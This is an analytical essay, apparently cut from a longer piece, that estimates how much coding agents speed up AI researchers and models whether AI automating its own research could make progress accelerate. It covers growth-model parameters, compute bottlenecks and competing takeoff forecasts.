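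Kwa therefore prefers output as a measure. If researchers choose their work sensibly, the amount of code they produce already reflects how useful they find it. The estimate becomes less reliable when they choose poorly.

### What could lower the estimate

The calculation so far assumes that AI speeds up all code equally. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, than with the code for a large training run. In a version of the model that allows for this, Kwa assumes that if low-stakes coding becomes eight times as fast, high-stakes coding becomes only twice as fast. Uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of their coding time researchers spent on low-stakes code before AI.

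Claude may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many, based on the length of developers' changes in METR's 2025 trial. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of 2.1 in the simple model and 1.84 to 2.08 in the version with two kinds of code. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Code per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level in early 2026 and later to 8 times, though newer models don't seem much wordier.

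Much of the additional code may also do new things that hardly matter. Kwa thinks this could bring uplift below 2 if people write such code more than 20 times as fast as before and it is worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. In the CES function, each additional line is already worth less than the last, but people may write even more marginal code than it predicts.

Researchers may spend more time coding simply because working with agents is fun. Kwa doesn't estimate this effect, but the Cobb-Douglas function gives an idea of its size. Suppose researchers now spend three-quarters of their time coding instead of half. Their other work falls by half, so an eightfold increase in coding output gives an uplift of √(8 × 0.5) = 2, about 30% less than if their other work had stayed the same.

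Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, together these bring the real increase in code closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questions which population the figure covers. This could matter a lot, because much of Anthropic's code goes into products such as Claude Code and Cowork, and an increase there doesn't mean that researchers have sped up as much.

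The open-source data of Demirer, Musolff and Yang offer a rough test of the formula. Cobb-Douglas would predict an uplift of about 4.2 from the 17-fold rise in changed lines, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. The test is unfair to Kwa because releases may understate the gain and many of those developers are much less active than Anthropic's engineers. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that line counts should be discounted substantially.

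Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had guessed about 1.55 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a similar estimate. Some of the difference is due to timing, since code output was still rising quickly that spring. For mid-2026, the lower half of the range from 1.5 to 2.5 seems more likely, because nearly all the objections imply a lower uplift and Kwa's estimate adjusts for them only slightly. The main reason for a higher estimate is that AI also helps with work other than coding.

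### From researchers to AI progress

Faster researchers still need compute for their experiments. Greenblatt's rule for combining the two is another Cobb-Douglas function:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means how many times as fast researchers work, and compute means how many times as much computing power they have for experiments. Doubling both doubles the speed of research. If compute stays the same, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research requires a labour uplift of about 3.5.

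Kwa compares the 3.5 figure with Anthropic's twofold threshold, but Greenblatt's rule covers only research on better algorithms, while the threshold concerns AI progress as a whole. Greenblatt attributes about a third of that progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. The overall speed of AI progress is therefore two-thirds of the speed of algorithmic research plus one-third. An uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, and doubling its speed requires an uplift of 5.3.

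So if researchers write eight times as much code, each could produce 2.8 times as much overall, research could move 1.8 times as fast and AI could progress 1.5 times as fast. Even without discounting wordy or useless code, this is consistent with Anthropic's judgement in April 2026 that its speedup was well short of a doubling.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

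| Labour exponent | Research speed at uplift of 2.83 | Speed of AI progress | Uplift needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37× | 1.24× | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77× | 1.51× | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07× | 1.71× | 3.7 |

A doubling would need the fortyfold uplift that Anthropic's own estimate seemed to imply only if the labour exponent were about 0.25, just outside the range Greenblatt allows. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the gap between 5 and 40 makes it look.

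In principle, a company's spending could indicate the right exponents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that if a company minimises its costs, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. If compute makes up 45% of such a company's research budget, buying 1% more compute raises spending by 0.45% and should produce about 0.45% more research effort.

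Data on spending are poor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a labour exponent of one third, an uplift of 2.83 would make research only 1.4 times as fast. But spending more on salaries adds researchers, whereas Greenblatt's labour term describes the same researchers working faster. Doubling everyone's speed helps more than doubling the headcount, because a larger staff has to coordinate and some work can't be split up. The exponent for speed should therefore be higher than the salary share, which makes 0.55 defensible, though still a guess.

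Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to improve on it. A company could ask research managers how much progress they would make, relative to now, with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If Greenblatt's rule also held for headcount, they would make about 1.46 times as much progress with twice the researchers, 1.37 times with twice the compute, and 2 times with both.

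The last question matters because Cobb-Douglas may be the wrong function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour replaces compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The estimates from their baseline model suggest that labour replaces compute easily. Those from a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to keep up with the size of frontier models, suggest that compute could be a hard limit.

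The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) makes little difference at present. If σ were 0.5 instead of 1, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of 1.55 instead of 1.77. The difference would be much larger for very large uplifts. Researchers working a hundred times as fast would make research 12.6 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule (σ = 1) but only 2.2 times as fast at σ = 0.5, and further uplift would add little to that. Greenblatt expects the rule to hold only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

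Kwa warns against taking comfort from a modest speed-up, because compute is growing too. If compute triples in a year, the rule gives about 1.6 times the research input without any help from AI. With eight times the compute and an uplift of 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as large, but AI would account for only a doubling. Kwa calls this progress 5.1 times as fast, which assumes that improvements don't get harder to find. Greenblatt's rule deliberately leaves out that complication.

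### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic's October securities filing reported that code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) treats this as 45 times the productivity. In every version of these models, that is true only if coding is the whole job. A Cobb-Douglas model with β = 0.5 gives 45^0.5 = 6.7 times the productivity. By Greenblatt's rule, that makes research 2.8 times as fast and AI progress 2.2 times as fast.

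An increase in uplift from 2.8 to 6.7 in one quarter is hard to believe, because each researcher would have had to become 2.4 times as productive over one summer. But the capability data don't rule this out. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration imply that AI's help has made progress about 1.6 times as fast since October 2025. The code multiples for the four quarters from October 2025 to September 2026 were 2.5, 5.8, 8 and 45. Applying both formulas to each multiple and averaging the results also gives about 1.6.

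The match is partly luck, since METR's figures are very uncertain and the exponents are guesses. It is also weak evidence for the 45 in particular, because replacing it with 10 lowers the average only to 1.4, and because code written in August may not affect a finished model until months later.

The larger problem is that the model loses its main attraction at 45. This is far from e², so the two effects no longer cancel out, and uplift ranges from 3.7 at σ = 0.5 to 12.2 at σ = 2. The extremes also require engineers to divide their time in strange ways. At σ = 0.5, coding would have to be 550 times as fast and take up 4% of their time, and at σ = 2 it would take up 96%. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its engineers divide their time. If coding now takes about a fifth of it, for example, σ is about 0.7 and uplift is about 4.9.

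A more basic problem is that the formulas need the amount of useful code, and line counts are an increasingly poor substitute for it. Even if Anthropic didn't change what it counts, agents that run overnight can produce lines with almost no human time, so engineers have little reason to hold back code of marginal value. If researcher uplift had stayed at 2.83, useful code would still be at 8 times the old level, and with 45 times as many lines, each would be on average about 18% as useful as a line of the old code. Given the wordiness, the abandoned prototypes and the tools that nobody would have written by hand, this is at least as plausible as everyone's productivity more than doubling over the summer. The 45-fold figure is therefore stronger evidence against raw line counts than against the model, though it also shows that Kwa's estimate was unusually precise only because the earlier count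 happened to be close to 8.

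## Growth models of when the feedback loop would accelerate

Greenblatt's rule gives the speed of research at one moment, for a given amount of AI help. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much the improved software adds to the next round of research. Economists study such loops with growth models, in which research improves technology and better technology can increase the amount of research.

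### The standard model of research

Most models of the loop start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software in this form:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, for example, the hours of researcher-quality work a company gets from a given amount of computing. E is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant. λ (lambda) is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

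The ratio r = λ/β is called the "returns to research effort". If effort grows steadily, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Epoch AI gives estimates of 0.25 and 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so doubling productivity takes three or four doublings of research effort.

In this model, a fixed amount of AI help gives only a temporary boost. Suppose AI doubles what every researcher gets done and then never improves. Progress is twice as fast at first, but the company uses up ideas sooner, and the growth rate gradually returns to what its growing staff would have sustained without the boost. If r is 1.2, the software ends up 1.2 doublings ahead of where it would have been. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every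 4.5 months, so the lead would be about five months.

### From r to doubling times

Now suppose AI does all the research and compute is fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. Good's argument that machines designing better machines would lead to an "unquestionable" explosion therefore assumes that r is above 1.

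The arithmetic is simple if there is no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1). At r = 1.2, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/1.2) ≈ 1.78 times as much research as the one before. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the next doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research, and twice the workforce needs 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the others take:

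| Doubling of A | Months at r = 0.7 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 3rd | 8.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 14.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10th | 65 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| All ten | 241 | 45 | 28 |

Full automation would probably also shorten the first doubling to well under 4.5 months, because it would add a huge workforce all at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems. They assume all of it goes to research, although much of it now serves customers.

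At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that even infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months in total. Taken literally, the model implies that A would then become infinite. Nobody expects this, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most models assume that it makes progress less than twice as fast. With λ = 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months at the same r and 37 months at r = 1.2.

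How far progress can accelerate also depends on how much more efficient software can become. At r = 1.2 and λ = 1, a tenfold acceleration requires software to become about a million times as efficient. By comparison, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If only another thousandfold improvement were possible, progress would peak at about 3.2 times its initial speed, which would still be a dramatic change but much less than an r above 1 might suggest.

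### Estimates of r

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is quite possible. Because the tests consist of computing, the estimate may reflect the return to running experiments more than the return to researchers' thinking.

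There is much less data on other software. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate each and measured research effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers. The median estimates of r were all above 1, but none was significantly above it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI and found substantial probability both above and below 1.

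Two 2025 reports from the research group Forethought are more favourable to acceleration: *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these estimates with a new one based on how quickly AI models are becoming cheaper to run.

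| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several areas | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Several of these estimates use much the same data, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's report worried that its formal presentation would lead people to think the numbers constrain the forecast. The worry is fair because the inputs are crude, even though the mathematics is sound.

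The most serious bias probably makes estimates of r too high. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover, and some software improvements help only when there is a lot of compute. Tadepalli cites research that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else, or about 9% a year. With research staff growing 2.3-fold a year, that would put r near 0.1. But this estimate is too low for a loop that starts from today's enormous clusters, where an idea that needs a lot of compute would help immediately.

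Other problems could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, including better harnesses, which have been important recently. They also treat improving AI researchers as equivalent to adding more of them, though Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. And Jones's model has described growth of a few per cent a year well, but nobody knows how well it works when research effort grows a hundredfold.

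Most of the estimates also rely mainly on data about the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run the model. More efficient training lets the company build a more capable model, but it is unclear how many extra researchers that improvement is equivalent to.

### Would experiments run out of compute?

The calculations so far count only labour as research effort, but a company with a fixed stock of chips can't double its experiments just by doubling its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

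How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute:

- If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and progress still accelerates when r is above 1.
- If σ is 1, Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 applies, and r has to exceed 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, as in the earlier example with σ = 0.5. Once effort stops growing, progress slows as ideas get harder to find, whatever the value of r.

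In the σ = 1 case, the published estimates of r also need correcting because compute was growing along with labour. Suppose research staff grew 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold. Total research input then grew 2.7-fold by Greenblatt's rule, so an estimate based on staff alone overstates r. With both corrections, the estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to about 0.87, below the threshold of 1. This is only a rough illustration because the growth rates come from different periods, but it shows that even the most favourable central estimate may not exceed the threshold once corrected.

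The evidence on σ is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu's baseline model implies easy substitution, but σ is about 0 in their second model, which assumes that experiments have to grow with frontier models. Doubling software efficiency halves the compute needed for a given experiment, but it also lets the company train a frontier model that is effectively twice as large. If a useful experiment has to be, say, a hundredth the size of the frontier run, the company can still run only as many as before. Both models use the same imperfect data on wages and research compute, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

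People who expect acceleration reply that experiments don't have to grow with frontier models. Researchers already predict the results of large training runs from small ones, and AI could help them improve these predictions. It could also find ways to make experiments need less compute, or ideas that need no experiments. But Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind current language models, has a large advantage at high compute and a fairly small one at low compute, so small experiments could have led researchers to underrate it.

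Choosing experiments better is a more promising way around the limit. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over human experts in TasteVal is by itself a one-time gain, equivalent to about twice as many chips for experiments. To sustain an acceleration, AI would have to keep getting better at choosing experiments as new ideas became harder to find. The trend in TasteVal is encouraging, but only for small experiments.

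### Training time, data and chip supply

Even an excellent idea doesn't help with further research until it is part of a working system. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of each cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, which is longer than the 2.8 months the table gives for the fifth doubling at r = 1.2.

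A fixed generation time would delay the acceleration without preventing it. If the AI researchers improved only once every three months, when a new model is ready, the tenth doubling at r = 1.2 would come after about 37 months instead of 28. Each generation would eventually bring about 1.2 times as many doublings as the one before, so growth would be faster than exponential but never become infinite. Companies can shorten the generation time by improving an existing model with further training or a better harness, as they already do between major releases.

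Data could also limit the loop. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, and much of AI research is similar. In biology, feedback often requires slow, expensive experiments. The loop could therefore accelerate in AI research while other abilities lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities, which need not speed up economic growth.

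Growth in chip supply works in the opposite direction. The models assume a fixed stock of compute, but Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. If that growth continued, and if AI did all the research and experiments weren't a bottleneck, software efficiency would settle into doubling about every three months even at r = 0.7. So progress could be fast even with r below 1, as long as companies can keep buying chips. Better AI could also bring in the revenue to buy more chips, but this loop is slower than the software loop because factories and power plants take years to build.

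### Partial automation

AI doesn't yet do all of the research, so the tasks left to people limit the loop much as in Amdahl's law. In Tadepalli's model, where α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, unlimited AI labour could multiply research by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. In Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the work in August. If AI could do that share of tasks, the ceiling would be 1.35 times the original amount of research with tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), and about 2.2 times at Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61. If AI could do 90% of tasks, the ceilings would be 10 times and about 370 times.

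Progress can accelerate even if AI never does every task. For that to happen, the compute needed for AI labour has to fall fast enough, which is the familiar condition that r exceeds 1, and the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough to keep raising the limit those tasks place on progress. Neither can make up for the other. More efficient AI labour is of little use if people can't keep up with their part of the work, and automating more tasks without improving efficiency spreads the same compute over more of them.

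Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges based on published estimates, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. This isn't a 49% probability of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the chosen ranges and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. Including that compute would presumably lower the figure, while fully accounting for AI with better research taste than any human could raise it.

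In Tadepalli's central estimate, the human-only share shrinks more than three times as fast as necessary, while efficiency grows only just fast enough. For the first result, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, as measured by METR, and none that is longer, and that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that only humans can still do. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, about 92% of that work would be automated each year.

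Anthropic's index suggests a slower change. The share of work that Claude didn't lead fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, or about 45% a year. Putting this rate into Tadepalli's formula lowers the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.8, so the condition would no longer hold. Automation often starts slowly and then speeds up, so the index may understate future rates. But AL4 work still needs a supervisor, so treating it as fully automated overstates the amount of automation. Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is therefore less certain than the simulations suggest.

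Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. From reported gains among engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. By their numbers, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At 9% a point, this raises research productivity by about half, short of the doubling needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

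The 15% threshold assumes that r is 1. If r were 1.89, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the same data would imply that the loop is already self-sustaining. If r were 0.83, the threshold would rise to over 18%. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. That is reasonable, because the uncertainty about r could move the threshold by more than the estimated gap between 9% and 15%.

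An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". For example, if a kernel uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI research can at most double its speed. Once those parts reached their limits, progress would depend on the parts that AI hadn't improved. A few quarters of accelerating progress would therefore be weak evidence that the loop can sustain itself.

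### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful number would be how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance is falling inside AI companies. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Companies could measure it by recording how much compute successive models need to complete the same set of research tasks. The tasks would have to stay secret, or a model might do well only because it had trained on them.

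Estimating r also requires knowing how fast research inputs have grown. Companies could publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending to run AI researchers, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input is growing faster than the estimates assume, r is lower than estimated.

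Neither measurement would show whether compute limits research. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving some teams more labour and others more compute for experiments, using AI agents as the extra labour to keep costs down. If σ is close to 0, giving a team many more agents without more compute should barely increase its progress. Companies could also check how often improvements found in small experiments survive in a frontier training run. If that rate stayed high as models grew, it would be good evidence that experiments don't have to grow with them.

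## Forecasts and expert disagreement about takeoff

The public doesn't have those measurements, so any forecast of takeoff depends heavily on judgement, and well-informed people disagree widely. They are also often arguing about different claims. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view that superintelligence is near into three:

- AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
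- This will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every mental task.
- Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

A person can accept the claim about automation and reject the one about rapid transformation. Each claim also covers both what will happen and how fast, so two people can agree about where AI is heading and still disagree about whether it will take two years or thirty to get there.

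### The forecast for 2027

All of the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Together, these forecasts imply that takeoff could well take months rather than years.

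Their main evidence is METR's estimate of a roughly 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. They infer that AI's help has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is consistent with METR's figures (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

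They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
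| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The best case for a date in 2027 comes from the straight-line method, because it doesn't assume a feedback loop. If models keep improving at the recent pace, they will reach the milestone that year. Anyone who disagrees has to argue that progress will slow or that the trend leaves out something essential to a researcher's job, such as choosing the problem.

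Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date is the weakest because the model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a very low probability, and keeping only the runs that produced one selects the most explosive ones. If a one-time gain from a new training method caused much of the speed-up, those runs would be a poor guide to 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the model gave later dates. They say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

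The forecast also depends on which value in METR's wide range is used. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of that range, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.24. That would not have been surprising, since according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the view of most sceptics, who expect a bottleneck. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or what it ruled out.

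### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project has published enough predictions with specific dates to have a track record. In *AI 2027*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later because they put most of the probability on the years after 2027.

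*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, though most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, which meant that the 15 months since the scenario's publication had brought about 11 months of predicted progress. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two findings are compatible because the 75% covers many measures and the five-month lead only one, but the July average gave little indication of the November result.

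The group's dates have moved a lot in both directions. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had slipped to late 2029. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and nobody else in the group expected one sooner. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, so the group's earliest median had moved about a year or more earlier in under three months.

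It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, and few other groups publish numbers that anyone can check. But dates that move this much in a quarter could move back as quickly. Overall, *AI 2027* appears to have predicted the right direction but somewhat too fast a pace on most measures. If METR is right, the group's later forecasts seem to have underestimated how soon AI would speed up research.

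### A large acceleration that people still direct

In the essay it published in mid-2026, Anthropic describes three possible futures.

In one scenario, the trend stalls and the exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from more data and compute, or because chip factories and power grids can't keep up. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. That is weak evidence, since an S-curve looks exponential until it bends. Anthropic expects major changes even if models stop improving. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a security programme, Mythos Preview found over ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, more than people could quickly patch.

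In the middle scenario, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. Efficiency gains compound, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic says we are probably heading for this future. But each person would have to become 100 to 1,000 times as productive, and in March 2026 Anthropic's researchers estimated that they were producing about four times as much. If compute also limits research, even a hundredfold gain per person would speed up progress much less than that.

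The last future is full RSI, in which the pace of AI development depends only on compute and on how quickly AI finds ways to use it better. People mostly supervise and verify. Anthropic calls this plausible, and says it is particularly unsure whether AI would solve the problem of keeping its successors safe or make it worse. Small faults in today's models could grow as they build their successors.

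The policy writer Dean Ball covers a similar range in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small efficiency gains and 200 explore new approaches. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says human researchers at a company make models about four times as efficient each year. Ball asks how much a huge automated workforce would add to that gain. If human researchers already find most of the useful improvements, the automated workforce might raise the annual gain by only 20%. If the researchers miss most of those improvements, the gain could be ten times as large.

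These cases are less far apart than they sound, because researchers usually measure progress in doublings:

| Ball's case | Efficiency gain per year | Doublings per year | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only | 4× | 2.0 | 1× |
| 20% larger gain | 4.8× | 2.3 | 1.1× |
| Twice the gain | 8× | 3.0 | 1.5× |
| Ten times the gain | 40× | 5.3 | 2.7× |

Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 1.7 falls between the last two rows. Greenblatt assumes that larger training runs account for a third of progress. The estimate still falls between those rows under that assumption, but algorithms would have to be improving about twice as fast to produce it. If the estimate is right, AI already has a larger effect than in Ball's moderate cases, even though he considered the tenfold case unlikely.

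Ball also predicted that 2026 would bring faster progress than any earlier year, partly because companies were about to start using much larger data centres. METR's findings support the prediction for Anthropic, though METR doesn't think growth in training compute explains the acceleration. Ball added that most people already can't keep up with AI, so they may not notice if it starts to improve much faster, and pundits may conclude that research automation was hype. This is harder to test but quite plausible.

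In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler, a researcher who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, describes recursive improvement as the work of many specialised tools rather than the usual picture of a single system that rewrites itself. Each tool makes some part of research easier, and people combine the tools into larger workflows. For example, researchers once worked out by hand the formulas used to adjust a model's weights during training. Software such as Theano automated this, which made neural networks accessible to many more people and helped start the deep learning boom. Many of today's tools are themselves AI systems that benefit from the research they speed up.

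Drexler expects removing a single bottleneck to have only a modest effect and removing all of them to cause a revolution. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time fits this well. He thinks the only open question about comprehensive research automation is when it will happen. He disagrees with *AI 2027* mainly about what the process will look like, and he thinks people can steer a collection of tools more safely than one powerful agent. Current practice fits his picture only partly. Companies use many agents with different jobs, but most are copies of a few general models, so a flaw in one model could affect many parts of the process at once.

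### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative to these forecasts is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*.

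Narayanan applied this view to company practice in a reply to Anthropic's automation index, arguing mainly from the precedent of software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected an explosion of software and the end of software engineering once AI could write nearly all code. Many companies have since reached that point. They ship software moderately faster but still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. Narayanan therefore expects no sudden change when the share of research that AI leads approaches 100%.

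The open-source data support this precedent, since AI tools raised commits much more than releases, and total use of new apps didn't rise. Narayanan's own group found in tests that research agents lack creativity and judgement, but he doesn't base his argument on this because companies might soon fix it. He points instead to a paradox in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. People may optimise for output because it is visible immediately, while they recognise real progress only in retrospect.

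METR's later estimate is a problem for this argument because it concerns an outcome of research rather than the amount of work. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, and AI now causes most of the acceleration, then one of the steps Narayanan doubted now holds at one company. He could reply that test scores on well-specified tasks are not the kind of progress that matters to users. That may be true for the economy, but the objection matters less for the feedback loop, because a model that is better at such tasks is also more useful for much of AI research.

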